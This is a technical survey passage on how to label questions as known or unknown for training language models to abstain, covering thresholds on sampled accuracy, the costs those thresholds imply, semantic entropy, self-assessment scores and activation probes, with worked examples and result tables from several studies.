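Yang and colleagues call the share of correct responses "expected accuracy". For their main experiment, they selected 8,000 TriviaQA questions from a pool in which Llama-2-13b-chat had answered half correctly at temperature 0. They then sampled ten responses to each and set the threshold at 0.1. They compared four ways to turn the result into a training target. Suppose that the model gets nine out of ten right when asked who was the first president of the United States:

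- ABSOLUTE uses one of the correct responses as it stands.
- CONFIDENCE-NUM puts a percentage before the answer, saying that the model is about 90% confident.
- CONFIDENCE-VERB uses words instead, on a scale that runs from "really not sure" to "absolutely certain".
- MULTISAMPLE makes ten training examples out of the question, nine with correct responses and one with a refusal.

For a question with no correct responses, all four methods teach the model to refuse.

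In the table below, "errors declined" covers the questions the original model failed, except those the trained model got right. "Correct answers lost" is the share of the questions the original model got right that the trained model declined. Overall accuracy also counts responses that express doubt but contain the right answer.

| Method | Errors declined | Correct answers lost | Overall accuracy |
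|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| ABSOLUTE | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| CONFIDENCE-NUM | 61.1% | 12.4% | 69.8% |
| CONFIDENCE-VERB | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| MULTISAMPLE | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The results of the two CONFIDENCE methods are the best evidence for graded targets. Both methods use the same cut between answering and refusing as ABSOLUTE, but the resulting models declined many more questions they would have answered wrongly and gave only slightly fewer correct answers. The difference was larger on 1,000 questions about who wrote particular scientific papers from 2023, whose answers the model couldn't have known. The ABSOLUTE model declined 34.2% of these questions and the CONFIDENCE-NUM model 87.3%.

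MULTISAMPLE is harder to compare with the other methods because it had more training and a higher effective threshold. It made one pass over ten times as many examples, while the others made two passes over theirs, so it had about five times as much training. The threshold is higher because of how the model was tested. If the original model answered a question correctly 30% of the time, a trained model that exactly reproduced the mix of targets it saw would put a probability of 0.7 on refusing. Yang and colleagues tested at temperature 0, where a model usually gives its most likely response, so this model would refuse, whereas ABSOLUTE would have trained it to answer. The effective threshold for MULTISAMPLE is around 0.5, or higher if the correct answers start in several different ways, because the probability of answering correctly is then split among them.

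These results did not carry over well to the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, where the MULTISAMPLE model declined only 9.5% of the questions it had previously got wrong. Adding 284 MMLU questions to the training data raised this to 79.0%, but the model then also declined 44.6% of the questions it had previously got right. With the same extra questions, the CONFIDENCE-VERB model declined only 14.6% of the questions it had previously got wrong. The one-in-ten rule is probably part of the reason, since a model that guesses among four options will rarely be wrong ten times in a row.

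### Keeping more than two categories

A builder can also keep the doubtful questions separate. Gekhman and colleagues did this with a scheme called SliCK, which names the four groups of questions in their ten-prompt test of PaLM 2-S. Let G be the share of correct answers among the 10 greedy responses and S the share among the 160 samples.

| Category | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | G = 1 | The greedy response is always right |
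| MaybeKnown | 0 < G < 1 | The greedy response is right with some prompts |
| WeaklyKnown | G = 0 and S > 0 | Only sampled responses are ever right |
| Unknown | G = 0 and S = 0 | No response is right |

The Unknown category seems reliable. After fine-tuning on other questions, the models got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. With fewer than ten prompts, more of the questions placed in the category turned out to be answerable.

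The lower edge of "known" is less reliable. If a model has a 2% chance of being right on each sample, it will be right at least once in 160 independent samples 96% of the time. One WeaklyKnown question asks what kind of work Scott McGrew does. The greedy responses included "Film director" and "Actor", and the samples included "Musician" as well as the correct "Journalist". This could be weak knowledge, but it also looks like guessing from a list of common jobs. For abstention fine-tuning, the builder can safely keep answers for HighlyKnown questions and can assign refusals to Unknown ones, but needs a threshold, or a graded target, for the two categories in between. Leaving both out would lose the MaybeKnown questions, which proved to be the most useful category for ordinary fine-tuning.

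The full scheme takes 170 responses per question, and Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million to label their dataset.

Meta described a related procedure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on that family of models. It is a useful example of what a large developer did in 2024:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
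3. Sample Llama 3's responses to the question.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each response is correct, using the passage as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge whether each response is informative.
6. If the responses are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use as the target.

Meta doesn't report the number of responses or a numerical threshold. The word "consistently" in its description suggests a rule closer to Yang and colleagues' than to Cheng and colleagues', with refusals only for questions the model nearly always gets wrong. Because the questions come from the pretraining data, the model has seen every fact at least once, so a wrong answer may mean it can't recall a fact it has stored. The procedure also depends on Llama 3 as a judge. A passage from the pretraining data is a poor reference on sensitive topics where that data contains contradictory or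 false statements, so Meta added a small set of labelled data on those topics.

The simple estimate k/n counts refusals as if they were wrong answers, and checking whether each response is informative avoids this. Suppose a model gives five right answers, one wrong answer and four refusals. Its accuracy is 0.5 over all ten responses but 0.83 over the six in which it gave an answer. Using k/n with a threshold of 0.75 would label the question unknown and train the model to refuse more often, although it is usually right when it answers. This is another reason to give refusals their own verdict, though a list of refusal phrases may not find them all. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested open models under stated scoring rules. In one condition, a model judge classed about 20% of replies as abstentions, and more than a third of these didn't begin with a phrase that a fixed list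 could match. Some of those had reached the length limit.

### What a threshold implies about costs

The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Let a correct answer be worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. The expected value of answering is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−c) = p − c(1 − p).

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which means

p > c/(1 + c).

Solving for c gives c = t/(1 − t), the penalty that a threshold t assumes for a wrong answer. A threshold of 0.5 treats a wrong answer as being as bad as a correct answer is good (c = 1). A threshold of 0.75 makes it three times as bad, and a threshold of 0.9 nine times as bad. Yang and colleagues' threshold of 0.1 makes it only a ninth as bad, which few builders of an honest model would accept if it were stated explicitly. A threshold of 1.0 would literally mean that a wrong answer is infinitely bad,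 but the all-ten rule acts like a threshold of about 0.93, so c is about 14 in practice.

If abstaining has value a, perhaps because the user then looks up the answer, the condition becomes p > (c + a)/(1 + c). With c = 3 and a = 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.8.

A wrong label lowers the expected score by (1 + c) · |p − t|, so errors near the threshold matter less than errors far from it. With c = 3, answering a question with an accuracy of 0.7 lowers the expected score by 0.2, while answering one with an accuracy of 0.3 lowers it by 1.8.

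The value of c can also help to compare training methods. The original model in Yang and colleagues' experiment answered 73.7% of the test questions correctly. That figure and the rates in their table imply that, per 100 questions, MULTISAMPLE withheld about four more correct answers than ABSOLUTE and prevented at most about five more wrong ones. MULTISAMPLE is therefore the better choice if c is about 0.8 or higher, but a bad one at c = 1/9, the value implied by the threshold they used to make the labels.

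However, the threshold for the labels doesn't determine how accurate the trained model will be. After supervised training with the all-ten rule, Cheng and colleagues' model answered 34.6% of the test questions and got 83% of those right. The labels required near-certainty, but the model had to predict from the question alone whether it would meet the threshold, and it was often wrong.

A higher threshold also can't make up for poor discrimination between easy and hard questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer using retrieved documents. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain raised its rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but afterwards it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The answerable questions it declined weren't much harder than average. Before fine-tuning, the model had answered 43.2% of them correctly, compared with 49.1% of all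 answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* concludes that the training moved models along the trade-off between attempting and abstaining without improving that trade-off.

Builders should therefore treat c/(1 + c) as a starting point. They can train one model on the labels from each of a few thresholds around that value, score each model on separate questions as (correct answers) − c × (wrong answers), and keep the model with the highest score. Unlike the truthful rate, this score doesn't depend on the test questions' knowledge labels.

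### Choosing the sampling settings

Ten responses per question are a reasonable start for a threshold in the middle of the range. The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for p = 0.5 is 0.16 with ten responses and 0.08 with forty. High thresholds need more responses. If all accuracies were equally likely beforehand, a question answered correctly ten times out of ten would still have a 31% chance of a true accuracy below 0.9. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take 28 correct responses out of 28. Real questions tend to be clearly known or clearly unknown, so ten out of ten is better evidence than this calculation suggests.

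It is wasteful to take forty responses to every question when most are far from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, a builder could proceed as follows:

1. Take ten responses to each question.
2. Label it unknown if four or fewer are right, and known if all ten are right. A question with an accuracy of exactly 0.75 would get four or fewer right only 2% of the time, and all ten right 6% of the time.
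3. Take thirty more responses to the remaining questions, and label them known if at least 30 of the 40 are right.

If a quarter of the questions need the extra responses, the average is 17.5 responses per question instead of 40. For a question with a true accuracy of 0.6, forty responses reduce the chance of a false "known" label from 17% to about 4%. Sampling won't reliably label questions that are almost exactly on the threshold, but mistakes on those do very little harm.

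The temperature can change the label as much as the threshold does. At temperature T, each token's probability becomes proportional to its probability at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. Suppose three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. With a threshold of 0.75, if the first answer is correct, the question is labelled unknown at temperature 1 and known at 0.5. Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect if the second answer is correct, because the model then gives that answer less often.

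If the product samples its responses, the builder should use the same temperature for labelling. If the product uses greedy decoding, sampled responses measure something users won't see, and repeating the greedy response adds no information. In that case, it is better to take one greedy response to each of several prompts like those users will write, as in the first part of SliCK. This shows whether the answer stays the same when the prompt changes slightly, which sampling many times from one prompt can't show.

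### A binary cut or a graded target

A binary cut suits a product that must either answer or decline, and it is easy to audit. But questions with accuracies of 0.74 and 0.76 get opposite targets, while those with 0.76 and 1.0 get the same one. Yang and colleagues' results support adding a statement of confidence if the product can show one. Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning also keeps the gradation, by giving less weight to questions that the model often gets wrong.

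Stated percentages need more care than verbal expressions of confidence. Nine correct responses out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy from about 56% to nearly 100%, so "about 90% confident" is a rough estimate for any single question. The errors may average out over many training questions, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether their models' stated confidence matched their accuracy. A builder who wants users to rely on the percentages has to test that separately.

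Another option is to fix the share of refusals instead of the accuracy. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) assigns refusals to a fixed fraction of the questions, those with the lowest confidence scores. This makes the refusal rate in the training data easy to control, but the implied value of c then changes with the difficulty of the dataset, so the same question could get a refusal in an easy dataset and an answer in a hard one.

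Whichever target they choose, builders should save the number of right, wrong and declined responses for each question, along with the prompt and temperature. They can then change the threshold or produce graded targets without sampling again. Cheng and colleagues applied all ten of their thresholds to the same ten responses per question.

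## Labelling from the model's confidence without reference answers

Counting right answers requires knowing what they are. A builder who wants to train on a company's support logs may have thousands of questions and no trusted answers. The usual substitute is the target model's own confidence. The builder computes a confidence score for each question, picks a cut-off, and labels the questions on the confident side as known. The training target for these questions has to be the model's own response, since there is no reference answer.

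### Token probability, agreement and semantic entropy

The cheapest score needs one response. If the response has m tokens, *t₁* to *tₘ*, *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* scores it by the average log-probability

s(q) = (1/m) · Σ log p(tᵢ | q, earlier tokens).

Dividing by m stops long answers from scoring low just because they are long. But the score covers only one wording of an answer, so it can understate the model's confidence. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" 0.4, neither looks very certain, although the model is 90% sure the answer is Paris.

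Measuring agreement among samples avoids part of this problem. The builder samples several responses and uses the share that give the most common answer as the measure of confidence. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) uses agreement to choose training data for reasoning. If enough sampled chains of reasoning reach the same answer, that answer is used in place of the missing reference. With free text, the builder also has to decide which responses count as the same answer.

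Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to handle this:

1. Sample several responses to the question.
2. Group them by meaning. Two responses belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a small language-inference model or a larger chat model can check.
3. Add up the probabilities of the responses in each group C to get P(C), and compute SE = −Σ P(C) log P(C).

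If the model in the Paris example gives the remaining 0.1 to "London", the entropy over wordings is 0.94 and the entropy over meanings is 0.33. A simpler version sets P(C) to the share of samples in the group, so it also works when token probabilities aren't available.

Suppose a builder asks the Han Solo question ten times. Seven responses name *Solo* in various wordings, two say "Rogue One" and one says "The Clone Wars". Then

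SE = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.80.

If seven samples had been "Rogue One" and two "Solo", the result would be the same. With ten samples, the score can range from 0 to log 10, about 2.30.

| Group sizes | Semantic entropy | Label at a cut-off of 0.75 | Label at a cut-off of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Known | Known |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | Known | Known |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | Unknown | Known |
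| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | Unknown | Unknown |

The second and third rows look reversed, because at an entropy cut-off of 0.75 a model that splits evenly between two answers passes, while one that gives the same answer seven times out of ten fails. Entropy measures spread, so a stray third answer can raise it a lot. A builder who mainly wants to know whether the most common answer is reliable could use the size of the largest group instead.

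Grouping can also go wrong. Kuhn and colleagues found their method 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA when they checked it against 300 hand-labelled responses. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post by the Oxford group behind the method, gives examples of two opposite errors. In one, the system separated full dates from answers that gave only the year, so a consistent model looked unsure. In the other, it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about what encephalitis inflames, which hides a real disagreement. Ambiguous questions also make the responses vary, so the builder still has to screen the questions first. OATML estimates that the whole process takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer.

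### Asking the model to judge itself

A builder can also ask the model whether its own answer is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with its own response and asked whether the response was (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model gives to (A) is called P(True). Showing the model five of its own sampled answers first made the scores noticeably better on short answers, but helped less on long ones. Without worked examples in the prompt, most scores were near 50%. Adding examples mainly brought the scores closer to the true success rates and did less to improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. A builder who fits a cut-off mostly needs the ranking, so the examples matter less for labelling.

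P(IK), the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate, before it answers, of its chance of answering correctly. To train this estimate, Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and sampled 30 responses to each TriviaQA question. A question with 20 right responses and 10 wrong ones went into the training data as 20 copies marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". The training therefore needs reference answers, and P(IK) only helps with questions that lack them if it transfers to those questions.

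The model's confidence scores transferred unevenly to new tasks. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen known question scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After training on TriviaQA alone, the largest model reached 0.86 on new TriviaQA questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.62 on school maths problems and 0.61 on a story-completion task. Its confidence scores on new tasks were also mostly too low, so a cut-off carried over from trivia would label many known questions as unknown.

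Stated confidence is what the model reports in words or percentages. Kadavath and colleagues tried training a model to state a percentage, saw no major gain in early experiments, and used the extra output instead. An and colleagues tested models without further training, asking them to answer and then say whether they were sure. On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B's combined score for answering and abstaining was 55.0 with this method and 74.4 after R-Tuning. No model in that comparison was trained on labels from stated confidence, but stated confidence sorted the questions too poorly to be a promising source of labels.

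### Training on certainty labels

Tjandra and colleagues ran the main experiment on semantic-entropy labels. They sampled ten responses per question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct at temperature 1 and tried nine entropy cut-offs from 0.25 to 2.25. With the lowest cut-off, a question is labelled "known" only if all ten responses agree, while with the highest it is labelled "known" unless all ten differ. For known questions, the training target was the model's own response at temperature 0.1.

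They scored the trained models by their distance from a perfect one. With D test questions, C correct answers and I wrong ones,

AED = √((I² + (D − C)²) / 2D²).

Lower is better, and a model that refuses everything scores 0.71. "New datasets" in the table means datasets the model hadn't trained on.

| Source of labels | Sentence answers | Short answers | Sentence answers, new datasets | Short answers, new datasets |
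|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, grouped by Llama-3-70B | 0.364 | 0.428 | 0.406 | 0.473 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by a small model | 0.411 | 0.427 | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.485 |
| One graded response (R-Tuning) | 0.399 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.508 |
| No fine-tuning | 0.380 | 0.467 | 0.425 | 0.525 |

Tjandra and colleagues report their largest improvement, 30.1%, over entropy computed on wordings. The better version of semantic entropy lowered the distance by 7–9% compared with labels from graded responses.

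Even that comparison favours semantic entropy. The semantic-entropy labels used ten responses per question, while the graded labels used one. The grader was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model being trained, and Valjakka and colleagues later found Llama-3-8B very lenient towards wrong answers. The semantic-entropy models also had their cut-off chosen on 500 graded validation questions per dataset, and the first two columns report results on those same questions. So the experiment shows that semantic-entropy labels can beat noisy correctness labels based on one response, but not that they beat labels based on ten well-graded responses. It also needed some reference answers.

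*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* compares correctness labels with confidence labels on six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using token probability to measure confidence. The comparison is at matched coverage, meaning that both trained models answer about the same share of questions. Before training, 44.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were wrong. After training, 14.9% were wrong with correctness labels and 16.4% with confidence labels. The difference between the two kinds of label was not detectable for any of the six models. But the trained models answered few questions. Qwen3-4B answered only 9% of the 700 test questions, or about 63, which is too few to reveal a moderate difference. Each model was also trained only once with each method.

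### How well the signals predict correctness

In recent tests, most of these signals performed well above chance but were far from reliable. For Gemma-7B on five datasets, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.72–0.84 for semantic entropy and 0.57–0.79 for P(True). The version of semantic entropy that only counts samples always scored within 0.005 of the version that uses token probabilities, so builders lose almost nothing by only counting samples. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, average token probability scored 0.73–0.86 and required only a single response, though the models and questions were different.

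The performance of semantic entropy depends heavily on how answers are grouped. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.610 over 18 combinations of model and dataset, which rises to 0.726 with a different test of whether two answers match. Grading errors also affect these figures. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) simulates noisy correctness labels and finds that they shrink the measured gap between good signals and random ones.

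The evidence on reasoning models is thinner. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) tests DeepSeek R1, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, but it uses a measure based on preference graphs, not semantic entropy. On HotpotQA, a factual question set, that measure hardly varied between repeated trials, so the variation did not help identify wrong answers. On synthetic maths problems, it still separated right answers from wrong ones. If semantic entropy behaves similarly, it will be least useful on the factual questions that abstention training mostly uses. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models are more accurate but worse at abstaining, which is a reason not to treat their willingness to answer as a sign of knowledge.

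### When the model repeats a false answer

Semantic entropy, like R-Tuning-U, can't detect a wrong answer that never varies. If the target model wrongly answers "Rogue One" all ten times, the builder labels the question known and trains the model to repeat the mistake. This is the main objection to certainty labels. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the inventors of semantic entropy, told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method wouldn't catch consistent mistakes.

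In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the greedy response is wrong and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as that response. They tested how well each signal separated correct answers from self-consistent errors, and from errors where the responses varied in meaning. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two datasets.

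| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here because Tan and colleagues selected errors with no variation in meaning. The drop in the other two signals is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it. P(True) kept some predictive power and beat semantic entropy in seven of the eight comparisons, so it is worth computing when all the samples for a question agree.

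Across nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that errors varying between samples became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes of larger models. Sampling at temperature 1 would probably expose some of them by making the answers vary. A second model may also help to find them, since Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

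Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked at wrong answers to questions that a model had answered correctly under another prompt. The model was highly certain in 9–43% of these errors, depending on the model, dataset and certainty signal. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, 36% of all items were wrong but confident enough to keep as training targets. The cut-off must have been loose, because in the paper's matched comparison each model trained on confidence labels gave wrong answers to fewer than 8% of the questions. The rate of confident errors therefore depends partly on the cut-off the builder chooses.

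### Whether certainty is the right thing to label

Defenders of certainty labels can reply that a model is mistaken but honest if it is sure of "Rogue One" and says so. *HACK* draws on an older distinction between an untruthful answer, which is false, and a dishonest one, which doesn't match what the model holds to be true. On this view, training the model to say "I don't know" in this case would teach it to misreport its own state. Tjandra and colleagues make the related point that correctness labels come from outside the model and may therefore be a poor teaching signal.

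The reply has some merit, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the label marks knowledge. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, a wrong response is never honest, however certain the model is, and a user who is told "Rogue One" is misled either way. The reply also assumes that a model's certainty shows what it holds to be true. The confident errors in *HACK* are evidence against this, because the same models could give the right answer when asked differently. Those errors are dishonest by Simhi and colleagues' own definition, and a certainty label would reinforce them.

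Certainty labels are defensible for teaching a model to report how certain it is of its answers. If a product's users will take its answers as true, these labels are a fallback for questions that have no reference answers.

### Setting the cut-off with a small graded sample

Even without a trusted answer for every question, people can usually research the answers to a couple of hundred. The builder should draw these questions at random from the ones to be labelled, grade the target model's responses, and find the confidence cut-off that works best on them. *HACK* picks the cut-off that minimises the number of wrong answers on the certain side plus right answers on the uncertain side, which treats both mistakes as equally bad. If keeping a wrong answer is c times as bad as keeping a right one is good, the builder should instead use the same score as for choosing a knowledge threshold, which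 is the number of right answers kept minus c times the number of wrong answers kept.

The counts below are invented to show the calculation for 200 questions.

| Semantic entropy | Right | Wrong | Score if the cut-off is here, c = 1 | Score if the cut-off is here, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all ten agree) | 81 | 9 | 72 | **54** |
| Above 0, up to 0.6 | 28 | 12 | **88** | 46 |
| Above 0.6, up to 1.0 | 12 | 18 | 82 | 4 |
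| Above 1.0 | 8 | 32 | 58 | −84 |

With c = 1 the best cut-off is 0.6. With c = 3 the builder should keep only the questions on which all ten responses agree.

No cut-off on semantic entropy can select a more accurate group than the one in the first row, where the model's answer never varies and is right on 90% of the questions. If c is above 9, the score is negative at every cut-off, so the builder has to add another signal, find reference answers for the consistent group, or refuse everything. The 90% is a rough estimate, based on nine errors in 90 questions. The group's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 96%, so a builder with a high c should grade more questions from this group.

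Simhi and colleagues set their cut-offs using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The natural mix gave lower certainty cut-offs, which classed more errors as confident, and they wanted a strict test of whether confident errors exist. For labelling, balancing the sample implicitly changes c. If 80% of the model's answers are right, giving the two groups equal weight makes each wrong answer count four times as much as a right one. Keeping the natural mix and stating c is clearer.

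A cut-off is also specific to one model and one sampling method. In *HACK*, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a certainty of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a certainty of 0.9 or more. Applying a cut-off fitted on the base model to the instruction-tuned version would label far more errors as knowledge.

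## Labelling from the model's internal activations

Token probabilities, agreement among samples and stated confidence all come from the model's output. A builder who has the model's weights can also train a probe on its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for every token (4,096 per token at each layer in Llama-3-8B). Before the model starts its answer to a question, the probe can predict whether that answer will be correct.

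### How a linear probe works

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest kinds of probe:

1. Give the model a question and save the activation h at the question's last token.
2. Let the model answer, and grade the answer.
3. Average the activations of the questions it got right to get μ₁, and those of the questions it got wrong to get μ₀.
4. Take the direction from one average to the other, w = μ₁ − μ₀, and the midpoint μ between them.
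5. Score any new question by how far its activation lies along that direction: score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖.

A positive score puts the question on the "right" side of the midpoint. Logistic regression, the other common choice, fits w and a constant b to the graded examples and turns w · h + b into a probability. Both methods draw a flat boundary between the two groups, so researchers call the probes linear. Training them takes few graded questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540.

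The builder can also read the activation after the model has answered, but how well the probe works then depends on which token is read. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) compared token positions for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA. The probe's AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the token that completes the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

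A probe applied only to the question's activations gives the same output for right and wrong responses to that question, because those activations are computed before the response. This matters little for a knowledge label, which describes the question. Probing activations after the answer is better for checking a particular response that the builder wants to use as a training target.

### What the signal adds

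Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, showed that a probe can estimate how much a model knows about a subject from the model's activations as it reads the subject's name. They gave each model the words "This document describes" followed by a name such as Napoleon, and trained the probe to predict the share of questions about that subject that the model would answer correctly. Across six models, the predictions had a correlation of 0.58–0.68 with actual accuracy. The correlation for Wikipedia page views was only 0.25–0.32, so the probe was measuring more than fame. But a score of 0.55 for Napoleon doesn't show whether the model knows which military academy he attended. Someone building a dataset could use these scores to choose subjects to write questions about, but not to label the individual questions.

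These scores can also diverge from the model's answers. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned a model on text about one subject, then selected 85 other subjects on which its accuracy had dropped without a similar drop in the probe's score. Average accuracy on these subjects fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. Bypassing the model's later layers recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the facts were still encoded. A probe that detects such facts will produce false "known" labels if the labels are meant to predict the model's answers.

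The fairest baseline for a probe is a method that uses the model's own output. In Orgad and colleagues' main comparison on TriviaQA, the best probe scored clearly higher than the best output-based method for Mistral (0.85 against 0.75) and slightly higher for Llama 3 8B (0.83 against 0.79).

Probes would be more useful if they could catch the errors that semantic entropy misses, where the model keeps repeating one wrong answer. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 responses per question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. The probes identified questions with many different answers quite well (AUROC 0.84–0.90), but did much worse on questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59–0.67). These results give little reason to expect that a probe will catch repeated errors, although they don't directly test whether probes can separate those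 errors from correct answers.

### Where probes fail to carry over

A probe can score well without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that an activation also encodes the question's subject and format. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can predict which questions it will get wrong by recognising history questions. Training on the probe's labels would teach the model to refuse history questions, including those it can answer.

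Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues provide a way to check for this. They trained a second classifier on the question text alone, using embeddings from an unrelated model. The table gives AUROCs for three of their six models, with both classifiers trained on TriviaQA.

| Model and classifier | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Olympic medals | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, probe | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
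| Llama 3.1 8B, text only | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, probe | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, text only | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, probe | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, text only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

On TriviaQA, the training dataset, the text classifier scored higher than the probe for five of the six models. The classifier used a more flexible fitting method, which may explain part of the difference. A good score on the training dataset is weak evidence that a probe has found the model's knowledge. The results on birth years and cities are better evidence, because the probe scored higher for all six models there, and patterns in the wording of trivia questions were less help.

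The same probes were near chance on school maths. The activations may still contain the information, since a probe trained on one task can miss a signal that another probe would find. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) trained probes on reasoning problems, and on every dataset they were better than a text-only classifier at predicting whether the model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed.

Orgad and colleagues tested transfer among ten datasets. Most probes scored above chance on datasets they hadn't seen, but they rarely beat the model's output probabilities, which can be used without training a probe. The exceptions were mostly probes trained and tested on similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. Training on a mixture of datasets may help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for some kinds of falsehood failed on others, and one had an AUROC of about 0.28,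 so it usually ranked a true and a false statement in the wrong order. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on each of them. That study concerned true and false statements, so it is only indirect evidence about predicting whether a model can answer a question.

### GeoDe step by step

An and colleagues based their labelling method, GeoDe, on the idea that a probe is most reliable on examples far from its decision boundary. They used TriviaQA's 87,622 training questions.

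1. Ask the target model 10,000 of the questions once each, and grade the responses as right or wrong.
2. Save each question's activation x at the last token and final layer, and fit a logistic probe to the grades.
3. Compute the activations for the other 77,622 questions, and find each one's signed distance from the probe's boundary, d(x) = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖.
4. Keep the 25% with the largest distances in either direction, about 19,400 questions.
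5. Label the kept questions known if d is positive and unknown if it is negative.
6. Fine-tune the model on the reference answers to the known questions and "I don't know" for the unknown ones.

To see how the distance works, suppose each activation vector has only two numbers, and the probe has w = (3, 4) and b = −5. Then ‖w‖ = 5.

| Activation x | w · x + b | Distance d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
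| (4, 2) | 15 | 3.0 | Keep, with the reference answer as target |
| (1, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.08 | Drop |
| (−1, −1) | −12 | −2.4 | Keep, with "I don't know" as target |

The distance formula printed in the paper takes the absolute value of w · x + b. That works for choosing the farthest questions, but it would make every distance positive, so every question would be labelled "known". The paper's later steps use the sign, which is necessary for the method to work.

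In this version, the model never answers the 77,622 questions during labelling. A second version has the model answer them and reads the activation after the answer.

The table compares the first version with two baselines. One is the replacement version of R-Tuning, and the other takes its labels from the probe but skips the filter. The combined score is the harmonic mean of a score for answering and a score for abstaining.

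| Model and method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, probe labels without filter | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, probe labels without filter | 73.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, GeoDe | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

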